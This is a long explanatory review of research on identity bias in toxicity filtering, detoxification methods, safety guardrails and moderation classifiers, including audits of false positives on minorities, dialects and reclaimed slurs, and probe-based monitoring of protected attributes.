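One detoxification method steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, away from activations that a classifier associated with toxicity. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African American English as for equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Another method, which had an adjustable strength, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its highest setting. Given the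 first half of a tweet in African American English, the detoxified models also tended to change the subject.

GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so these numbers give little evidence of how badly a modern model would do. But the cause remains, because any filter or detoxification method can reproduce the mistakes in its labels.

### Adding abuse to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to training data instead of filtering such text out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a share of 4chan text that ranged from zero to 25%.

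They expected this to help because a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They defined the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. If the direction for toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving an activation 5 units along it also moves it 4 units along another concept's direction, compared with 2 units if the entanglement is 0.4. In a toy network representing 12 patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. A model trained on little abusive text might therefore be hard to detoxify without damaging something else.

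Probes on the Olmo model trained with 25% 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements, but only by about one percentage point on average. The average may understate the benefit, because more attention heads (components that carry information between words) had especially accurate probes, and steering needs only a few such heads. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity and used Perspective to score the resulting text on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen's statements about minorities and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

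| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. Its advantage was less consistent at higher steering strengths. With medium steering, it had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The statements for the probes also came from ToxiGen, which may have helped the result on that benchmark.

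Steering worked best in this experiment with 10% 4chan text and became less effective with more. The benefit of adding 4chan text also depended on the detoxification method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached a ToxiGen score of 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 with clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers benefited little, with scores of 37.6 with 10% 4chan text and 39.3 with clean data.

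A less drastic option is to keep the toxic text already in the data and label it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* proposed this, using either a toxicity score or a plain statement that a passage is toxic. When Li and colleagues tried the plain statement, the model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the clean model's score, but its score on RealToxicityPrompts barely changed.

### Removing toxic sentences

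Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found a benefit from removing toxic or hateful sentences from training data. BabyLMs are compact models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the training sentences, and the researchers trained one model without them.

The bias test uses pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model scores 50. Dropping the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced performance on tests of grammar and general knowledge.

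Weaker models tend to have lower bias scores, so the loss of performance might have explained the drop in bias. To check, the researchers trained another model after removing the same number of non-toxic sentences. Its performance fell by as much, but its bias did not. Toxic sentences therefore contributed to the bias in a way that non-toxic ones did not. A stricter control would have removed harmless sentences about the same groups, since a model trained on less text about a group may learn fewer associations with it, good or bad.

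The results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the experiments differ in scale and in what they measured.

| | Adding 4chan text | Removing toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About a billion parameters, writes text | Compact, fills in missing words |
| Training data | 20 to 26 billion tokens | About 100 million words |
| Outcome | Toxicity of the text it writes | Preference for stereotyped sentences |
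| Treatment after training | Steering, prompting or fine-tuning | None |

In both experiments, the model trained on more abuse behaved worse before any treatment. Adding abuse would therefore be a poor choice for a developer unless they control the finished product and can treat the model first, rather than releasing it untreated for anyone to use. Neither team measured the other's outcome, so nobody knows whether the steered 4chan model would still prefer stereotypes. It might, because people can express stereotypes politely.

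Trhlik and colleagues also tested ways to rebalance identity in the data without removing it. For every sentence that contained a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the data by about 59%. Bias fell, and with longer training the model performed almost as well as the original. Randomly changing references to race and gender throughout the data reduced bias even more and slightly improved performance. These methods keep mentions of minorities in the training data while weakening the links between groups and stereotypes, so they are more promising than filtering, but they still need testing at a larger scale.

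### How a classifier learns that "gay" signals abuse

In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers trained to detect toxic comments relied on identity words. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are abusive, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. A classifier that looks at single words will learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse, so it will rate "My gay brother is getting married" as more likely to be abusive. This can happen even if every comment is labelled correctly, because the word and abuse really are correlated in the training data.

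Dixon's team proposed balancing the training set. Adding 5,000 harmless comments that contain "gay" would reduce the abusive share of comments containing the word to 600 in 6,000, or 10%, so the word would no longer signal abuse.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) examines a blunter remedy, which it calls blindness. Blindness replaces every identity word on a list with a single token, IDENTITY, so the classifier can detect that a sentence mentions a group but not which one. Two sentences that differ only in words on the list always get the same score. The following invented pairs show what information the token removes.

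| Original sentences | What the classifier reads | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "My gay brother is getting married" and "My straight brother is getting married" | "My IDENTITY brother is getting married" | Nothing that matters for detecting abuse |
| "Of course a Jewish family owns the bank" and "Of course a Methodist family owns the bank" | "Of course a IDENTITY family owns the bank" | The antisemitic stereotype |
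| "They hired a gay teacher" and the same sentence with a slur in place of "gay" | "They hired a IDENTITY teacher" | The insult |

In the second row, the two sentences differ only in the group they name, and only the first draws on an old prejudice. The classifier has to know which group is named to recognise that prejudice. Leaving the slur off the list would keep it visible, but then someone has to decide which words are slurs, and for some words that depends on the speaker. Some people use "queer" as an insult, while others use it to describe themselves.

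The token also does not stop over-flagging. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments containing "straight" are abusive, compared with 600 of 1,000 containing "gay". Once IDENTITY replaces both words, 700 of the 2,000 comments containing the token are abusive, or 35%. The classifier then gives the comment about the gay brother's wedding a lower abuse score than before and the one about the straight brother's wedding a higher score. The two scores are now equal, but both are well above the 10% average.

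Other words can also reveal the group, just as "Morehouse" does on a résumé. In the 2018 paper's example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the groups' names are removed. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) used the token more cautiously, as one of three ways to create extra training examples, along with replacing and swapping identity words. Its classifier could therefore still learn from sentences that named a group.

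### Training a classifier to forget a dialect

No word list can hide a dialect, which shows in spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, therefore tried to train a network not to represent African American English. They used adversarial training, as Zhao and Gordon had on census data. After ordinary training, they alternated between improving the adversary, which tried to predict each tweet's dialect, and updating the main network to minimise:

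$$\alpha\,L(\text{abuse prediction}, \text{abuse label}) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\text{dialect prediction}, 0.5)$$

$L$ is the loss. The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in African American English. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which put 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect.

Even so, most of the information stayed. The adversary's accuracy fell by only about 6 to 10 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. With further training, accuracy at detecting abuse dropped sharply. A new probe might also have recovered more of the dialect information than the adversary did, as happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

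The effect on over-flagging was mixed. When the researchers trained on a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by less than one point. With another dataset of 25,000 tweets, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That increase is weak evidence by itself, because annotators had labelled 97% of the African American English tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. A separate set of 20,000 tweets, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, showed no improvement either.

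The 97% figure also helps explain why the dialect was so hard to remove. If nearly every tweet in a dialect is labelled "toxic", the dialect predicts the label very well, and a network that no longer represents it will match the labels less often. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from matching the labels of prejudiced annotators. Earlier research by Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call such tweets abusive when told about the dialect. That information made their judgements fairer, and a classifier that no longer represents the dialect cannot take it into account in the same way.

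### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several automated remedies with correcting the labels. One remedy trained the classifier alongside a simpler model that used only dialect, which encouraged the main classifier to rely on other evidence. Another kept only the third of the training examples that were hardest for the classifier, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy examples.

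To correct the labels, the researchers had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

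The table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless tweets in African American English, and how often it flagged any tweet by people who had reported their race in a survey.

| Training method | Harmless tweets in the dialect | White authors | African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Trained against a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
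| Hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Training on the hardest examples reduced errors on African American English but left the gap between Black and White authors almost unchanged. Correcting the labels narrowed the gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, though this comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translation method in real systems, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. They recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the data.

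Automated methods also had trouble with individual words. Training the classifier to rely less on swear words cut false alarms on harmless tweets containing them from 65% to 44%, but it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised false alarms on words such as "gay" and "Muslim" from 10% to 14%. The original classifier flagged 86% of harmless tweets containing slurs or reclaimed words, although the test set seems to have contained very few such tweets.

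### Does it help to know who the annotator is?

If annotators from different groups judge a text differently, information about who they are might help a system predict their judgements. This information describes the text's reader, whereas the earlier uses of identity concerned its writer or the group it mentions. Earlier studies disagreed about whether reader information helps, and two studies from 2026 explain much of the disagreement.

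Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each person's judgement into three parts:

$$y = c + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is how people in general judge the text, $\delta$ is the typical difference for people with this reader's characteristics, and $\varepsilon$ is everything particular to this reader. In three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

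Demographic information therefore barely improved predictions about individuals. Language models prompted to reason about a reader's profile reached a balanced accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 58.7% without the profile. But personal differences tend to cancel out in an average. Averaging across 25 people cuts the variance they contribute to one twenty-fifth, while a shared group difference stays the same size. Using the profiles to predict the average judgement of everyone who rated a text reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.128.

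Some of that improvement may come from variety alone. Without the profiles, a model gets the same prompt for every reader and tends to give the same answer. With different profiles, its answers vary, and their average is less extreme, which can bring it closer to the truth even if the model misjudges who would object. In a more direct test of whether the models could tell which groups would react unusually to a particular text, the best method beat chance by less than four percentage points.

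Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, checked for this kind of problem using shuffled profiles, which assign demographic information to the wrong people. They split a hate speech dataset with 11,143 annotators into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographic information helped most when annotators largely agreed about the training examples but disagreed about the test examples. In one such case, adding real profiles raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, while adding shuffled profiles gave 64.5. When annotators disagreed a lot about the training examples, real profiles made almost no difference.

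How the system receives the information matters too. Adding profiles to the prompts of three older open models lowered their AUC by 2 to 8 points on a dataset of offensive comments. Cai and Zafarani got better results from a classifier that first judges the text alone and then adjusts its answer for the reader, adjusting more when it is less certain. The adjustment raised one classifier's AUC from 71.6 to 75.7 on the same comments, but only from 87.1 to 87.4 on the larger hate speech dataset. When all annotators agreed on a text, the adjustment could make predictions worse.

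These gains are too small and uneven to justify collecting individual users' ethnicity or sexuality to predict what each will find offensive. There is a better case for using volunteers' profiles to estimate how often members of a group would object to a disputed text. A moderation system could use that estimate without inferring the identity of anyone who posts or reads the text.

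## Audits of content filters and safety classifiers in use

A moderation system can flag harmless text about identity, such as a post about coming out (a false positive), or miss abuse (a false negative). Either error can occur because the system relies too heavily on identity or represents it poorly. If a filter treats the word "transgender" as a sign of pornography, removing that association would help. But a system that can't distinguish friendly uses of a slur from hostile ones, or that classifies contempt for women as a private quarrel, needs more information about identity, and removing what it has would probably make it worse. Recent audits have found both kinds of error, though a raw flag rate seldom reveals the cause.

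### Flag rates for different groups

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, including the sexual word list used to filter C4. The other three were guardrail models, which label a deployed model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that were flagged by each system. It omits one filter that flagged almost nothing.

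| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the 38% for Llama Guard is not the share it flags of all text about transgender people. On 257,210 other sentences from the same documents, each guardrail flagged only about 1.5% to 4.2%.

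The way sentences were selected could also create part of the gap between groups. A sentence could enter the sample because it contained a sexual word, a slur or something a classifier labelled toxic, and sentences about transgender people contained a listed sexual word much more often than those about cisgender people. A guardrail that ignored identity and flagged 60% of sentences with a listed sexual word and 10% of the rest would flag 48% of the transgender sentences and 34% of the cisgender ones, which is close to MD-Judge's actual result. Nobody has shown that MD-Judge works this way, but the results of all three guardrails matched the sexual word list more closely than the other filters.

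The most extreme result probably has a similar explanation. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. A region needed only 50 sentences to be included, so a few websites with sexual advertising could have produced most of the Central American sample.

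Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, to test whether people would agree with the systems. They would have kept 88.5% of the content flagged by filters and 91.3% of the content flagged by guardrails. One sentence they would have kept praised two fictional characters: a lesbian, whom it called a "dyke", and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

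The two percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample contained more doubtful cases than usual. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, whereas a guardrail applies a safety policy. Someone could reasonably keep an advertisement for sexual services in training data and still not want a chatbot to write one. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their reasons could support opposite decisions on similar texts. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

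### Changing only the group's name

Changing only the group named in a sentence is a better test of whether identity itself affects a decision. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that people have labelled as hateful or not. They filled each of 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models from Chinese companies classified the resulting sentences.

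For each group $g$, they measured how much more often a model made mistakes than it did for the other six groups on the same set of templates, $T$:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

Here $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies template $t$ filled in with group $g$, and 0 otherwise. If a model fails to flag a hateful sentence about women but flags the same sentence about every other group, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it fails to flag the sentence for all seven groups, the template adds nothing.

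All four models scored at least 95% on the usual measure, average accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear gap.

The models also had to give a brief reason for each label. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hatred of a group, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Wang and Song compared 30 templates for Hy4. In 22 of them, the model treated the sentence about women as personal, or denied that it targeted a group, while citing protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did so in 9 of 16 templates. As in the hiring experiments, the stated reasons may not be what caused the decisions,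 but the labels did change with the group.

The models' distinction is sometimes reasonable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so a reader might interpret a threat against "that woman" as personal and the same threat against "that trans person" as hateful. This doesn't excuse Hy4's failure to flag a sentence that called women in general sickening. That error seems to come from too little understanding of misogyny, and hiding the group's name from the model would not fix it.

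Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants.

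GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When groups were compared on identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range almost zero to nearly 8), and most other differences disappeared. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

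This complicates any claim that a system over-flags a group because it reacts to the group's name. Flag rates also depend on the rest of the text, and Stranisci and colleagues did not swap identities to separate the two effects. Rerunning their transgender sentences with cisgender people in them would have shown how much of Llama Guard's 16.6-point gap came from identity. Wang and Song's results do not rule out this reaction in simpler classifiers, which can learn to treat identity words as signs of abuse.

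A gap that disappears in a swap test can still harm people. If a platform deletes a Black user's friendly post because it contains a reclaimed slur, the user still loses the post, even if the system would delete a similar post by anyone else. A platform therefore needs both the swap test, which measures whether the group's name changes the decision, and the raw error rate, which measures how errors fall on what people actually write.

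### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well language models recognise this use. The test set had 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur (the f-word) and a sexist one (the b-word). At least five people from the relevant community judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use. The study tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which is now rather old.

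The systems agreed poorly with the community. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Scores across the three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best scored 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and both needed extra definitions in the prompt to do so.

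WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Llama Guard 3, a fairer example, assigned reclaimed and hostile posts to largely the same categories, mostly hate, although its published policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people.

The systems seem to give too much weight to the slur and to have too little information about how a community uses it. When models explained why a use of the f-slur was reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people without being prompted to. For the n-word, they wrote in general terms about "communities" and empowerment, and mentioned Black people only when the prompt emphasised group membership.

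The comparison with human judgement is somewhat unfair, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system usually lacks this information. A platform could supply the author's race or sexuality, but it would first have to collect or infer it. Otherwise, the system has to rely on clues such as dialect.

After Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the community more often, but Llama 3 and WildChat became less accurate. They also tested ShieldGemma, which estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by an average of 0.06 for derogatory ones. The statement therefore mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient, and Chance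 and Chang warn that it could cause ShieldGemma to miss more real abuse.

### Harmless statements about minorities

Many harmless posts mention a minority without using a slur. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderators on 100 harmless and 100 toxic ToxiGen statements about groups, and on items from six other safety benchmarks. The table's third column gives the average false-positive rate on those six.

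| Model | Harmless statements about groups flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Toxic statements about groups missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 83% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 11% | 72% |

Llama flagged most harmless texts of any kind, so its 94% does not necessarily show severe prejudice against minorities. Some of this may come from the test format, in which the answer "A" meant "flag". When Hu swapped the letters on a different benchmark, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33%. Mistral is the clearest case of a model that may react specifically to identity, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Both models flagged a sentence that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing.

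OLMo almost never flagged harmless statements about a group, but it missed nearly three quarters of the toxic ones. One statement it missed was a polite proposal to exclude disabled children from public schools. A developer who judged fairness only by false positives would choose OLMo, even though it protected minorities least.

The dedicated guardrails in the same study also flagged sparingly. Across the benchmarks that suited them, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. Hu doesn't report results by group, so a guardrail with a low average error rate could still be unfair to one group.

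### Stigmas outside discrimination law

Guardrails do little to correct bias against the wider range of stigmatised groups. In their study of 93 stigmas, Gueorguieva and Caliskan also checked whether each model's matching guardrail would have prevented its biased answers. They ran all 10,360 questions through the guardrails and counted a biased answer as prevented if the guardrail flagged the question. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of biased answers that would remain if a guardrail flagged the same number of questions at random.

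| Guardrail | Questions flagged | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | After random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Moderation API | 23.5% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 31.0% |

Granite Guardian did slightly better than random flagging, Mistral's guardrail did about the same, and Llama Guard did slightly worse. The reductions of 10.4, 7.8 and 1.4 points therefore came mostly from blocking questions, and very little from detecting which ones would lead to bias. The models also remained more biased against groups that people see as dangerous.

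The categories the guardrails assigned support this. Llama Guard labelled only 44 of the 10,360 questions as hate, and Mistral's guardrail labelled 632 as hate or discrimination. Granite Guardian flagged 0.76% of the questions and prevented almost no biased answers when Gueorguieva and Caliskan used its social-bias setting instead of its general one. Some flags seemed to depend on keywords. For example, Llama Guard classified a question about a person who has sex for money under sex crimes.

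It isn't obvious that a guardrail should flag these questions. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has a stigmatised condition. The doctor may only need to be told not to, and blocking the question would prevent the model from giving that advice. The model would show bias if it answered that the doctor should refuse. A guardrail that checked answers would therefore be more useful here, but it would have to distinguish refusing a patient because they have HIV from refusing one for lack of space.

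Current classifiers can also pass stigma that is expressed in polite conversation. For *SDARE-BENCH*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,138 single messages and 1,388 group conversations based on the same 93 stigmas, including some without stigma for comparison. Before finalising the set, they screened the drafts with five classifiers for harmful content and removed any that a classifier flagged. Only 67 drafts were flagged, less than 3% of the total, partly because the researchers had asked for indirect wording.

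General-purpose models did better when asked directly whether stigma was present. Eight models averaged 69% accuracy on single messages and 74% on group conversations. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 89% and 98%, while Qwen3-8B scored 49% and 37%. The models were less accurate at naming the kind of prejudice, such as fear or pity, which they got right in 48% of single messages and 34% of group conversations. Giving them definitions of the labels improved some scores and lowered others, so unfamiliar terminology doesn't fully explain the errors.

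A model that recognises stigma when asked may still not object to it. Fong and colleagues had the models reply to the same conversations, most of which contained stigma and ended with a request for advice or wording. A classifier trained on experts' labels detected stigma in 31% of replies to single messages and 69% of replies to groups, rising to 97.5% when the other speakers all supported the stigmatising remark. DeepSeek had recognised stigma in nearly all the group conversations but still expressed it in 65% of its replies to them, so its failure to object can't have come mainly from not recognising the stigma.

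### Body size

The best-documented moderation case about body size involved human moderators. In March 2020, The Intercept published internal TikTok instructions to exclude videos from the app's recommendations if the user had an "abnormal body shape" or an "obvious beer belly", among other traits. The rules also covered people who were "chubby", obese or too thin, according to The Independent's *TikTok reportedly told moderators to 'suppress' content*. The stated reason was that unattractive or poor users could make new users less likely to stay.

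TikTok replied that the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use when The Intercept obtained them. Dazed reported that The Intercept's sources said the rules were in use in late 2019, and that the document's stated reason for them was to attract users, with no mention of bullying. The rules deliberately targeted body size, and removing a model's representation of it would not have stopped this. But a recommendation system trained on decisions made under such rules could learn to penalise fat people without any written instruction.

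Image classifiers provide more direct evidence about automated systems, but mainly about gender. A Guardian investigation, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), found that commercial tools rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than those of men, especially if they showed pregnant bellies or exercise. The reporters also tested medical pictures of breast examinations from the US National Cancer Institute, and the tools responded to the women's bodies without accounting for the medical setting. For one of these pictures, Al Bawaba reported, Google's tool gave its highest score for "raciness", Microsoft's was 82% confident the image was explicitly sexual, and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity.

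An academic audit supports the finding about gender. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three classifiers that detect images unsuitable for work and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people, so false positives do not always fall on the groups that face the most discrimination elsewhere.

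Newer audits examine image reward models, which score generated pictures for quality. Developers use these scores to choose which pictures to keep or to train image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted a generator's starting noise to increase the scores of several reward models. With one model, PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier labelled as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier might be biased against women, as those in Leu and colleagues' audit were, but a separate measure of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. With two other reward models, the adjustment turned more than 80% of pictures of Black people into pictures of people whom a classifier labelled as White, although the prompt did not mention race.

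*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested reward models on edited photographs of faces and found that they also gave higher scores to conventionally attractive ones. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because the instructions to its human raters put less emphasis on personal taste. A reward model with this bias could plausibly penalise fat people too, since many raters stigmatise fatness.

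No published audit seems to have changed only a person's body size and measured how a moderation classifier responds. Image editing makes such a test feasible. Auditors could vary the person's weight in ordinary photographs, keeping the clothes and pose the same, to see whether the classifier flags fat people more often. They would also need pictures with mocking captions to test whether it recognises abuse of fat people as readily as abuse of other groups.

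## Monitoring the attribute instead of removing it

The audits of filters and guardrails compared what the systems flagged, without looking inside them. A company that runs its own model can also read the activations while the model works, and leave the representation of the attribute in place. Monitoring race in a model that screens résumés would take four steps:

1. Choose something to read, either a probe trained on labelled examples or a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to race. Use fresh examples that resemble the real résumés to decide what counts as a positive reading.
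2. Take a reading as the model processes each résumé. A clue such as "Morehouse" may occupy only a few tokens, so the highest reading in the text can be more useful than the average.
3. After a positive reading, run the model again with the race direction moved to a neutral value, and compare the two results.
4. Apply a rule fixed in advance. For example, the company could send the application to a recruiter if race affected the result, and delete the reading if it didn't.

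A monitor that stops after step 2 raises an alarm whenever the attribute is present, so it would flag most Morehouse graduates, including those the model treats fairly. This is mainly useful where the information should be absent, such as in embeddings from which a company believes it has erased the attribute. Adding step 3 limits the alarm to cases where the model uses the attribute, which are the cases relevant to discrimination.

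The second alarm should compare scores as well as decisions. Suppose the model's score for "interview" is 0.4 higher than its score for "reject" before the edit and 0.3 lower after it. Race contributed 0.7 and changed the decision. For a stronger candidate, the same edit might reduce the lead from 3.0 to 2.3. The decision stays the same, but race had just as much influence, and the same boost could get a weaker candidate an interview.

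An edit can also change a decision by damaging the model. When Hu, Li and Gao reversed race neurons in Qwen at a strength of 5, the model corrected all the wrong answers they targeted. At a strength of 20, they had to class 63% of its answers as unknown. An overseer should therefore check that an equally large edit in a random direction does not change the decision.

### Showing users what a chatbot has guessed

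In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They obtained these estimates by training linear probes on the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Users could change an estimate, which steered the activations to match. Study participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

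The team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers several open chatbots. It measures separately how cues in a conversation change the chatbot's internal estimate of the user and how changing that estimate affects the answer. Across 120 requests, editing the estimate had the same effects as telling the chatbot about the user directly. As the researchers raised the user's estimated status, the chatbot suggested more expensive items. They trained the probes only on conversations in which language models played the users, but the probes identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy.

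Ordinary conversations with a chatbot may reveal less. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. On real conversations, it identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot to guess.

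However, the decoder agreed 73% of the time with how the chatbot seemed to classify the user, which the researchers inferred from its later behaviour, for example by asking it to write the user's biography. The decoder can therefore read the model's classification correctly even when that classification is wrong. For detecting discrimination, the model's classification matters more than the user's actual attribute, because a model that misclassifies a straight applicant as gay may reject them for it.

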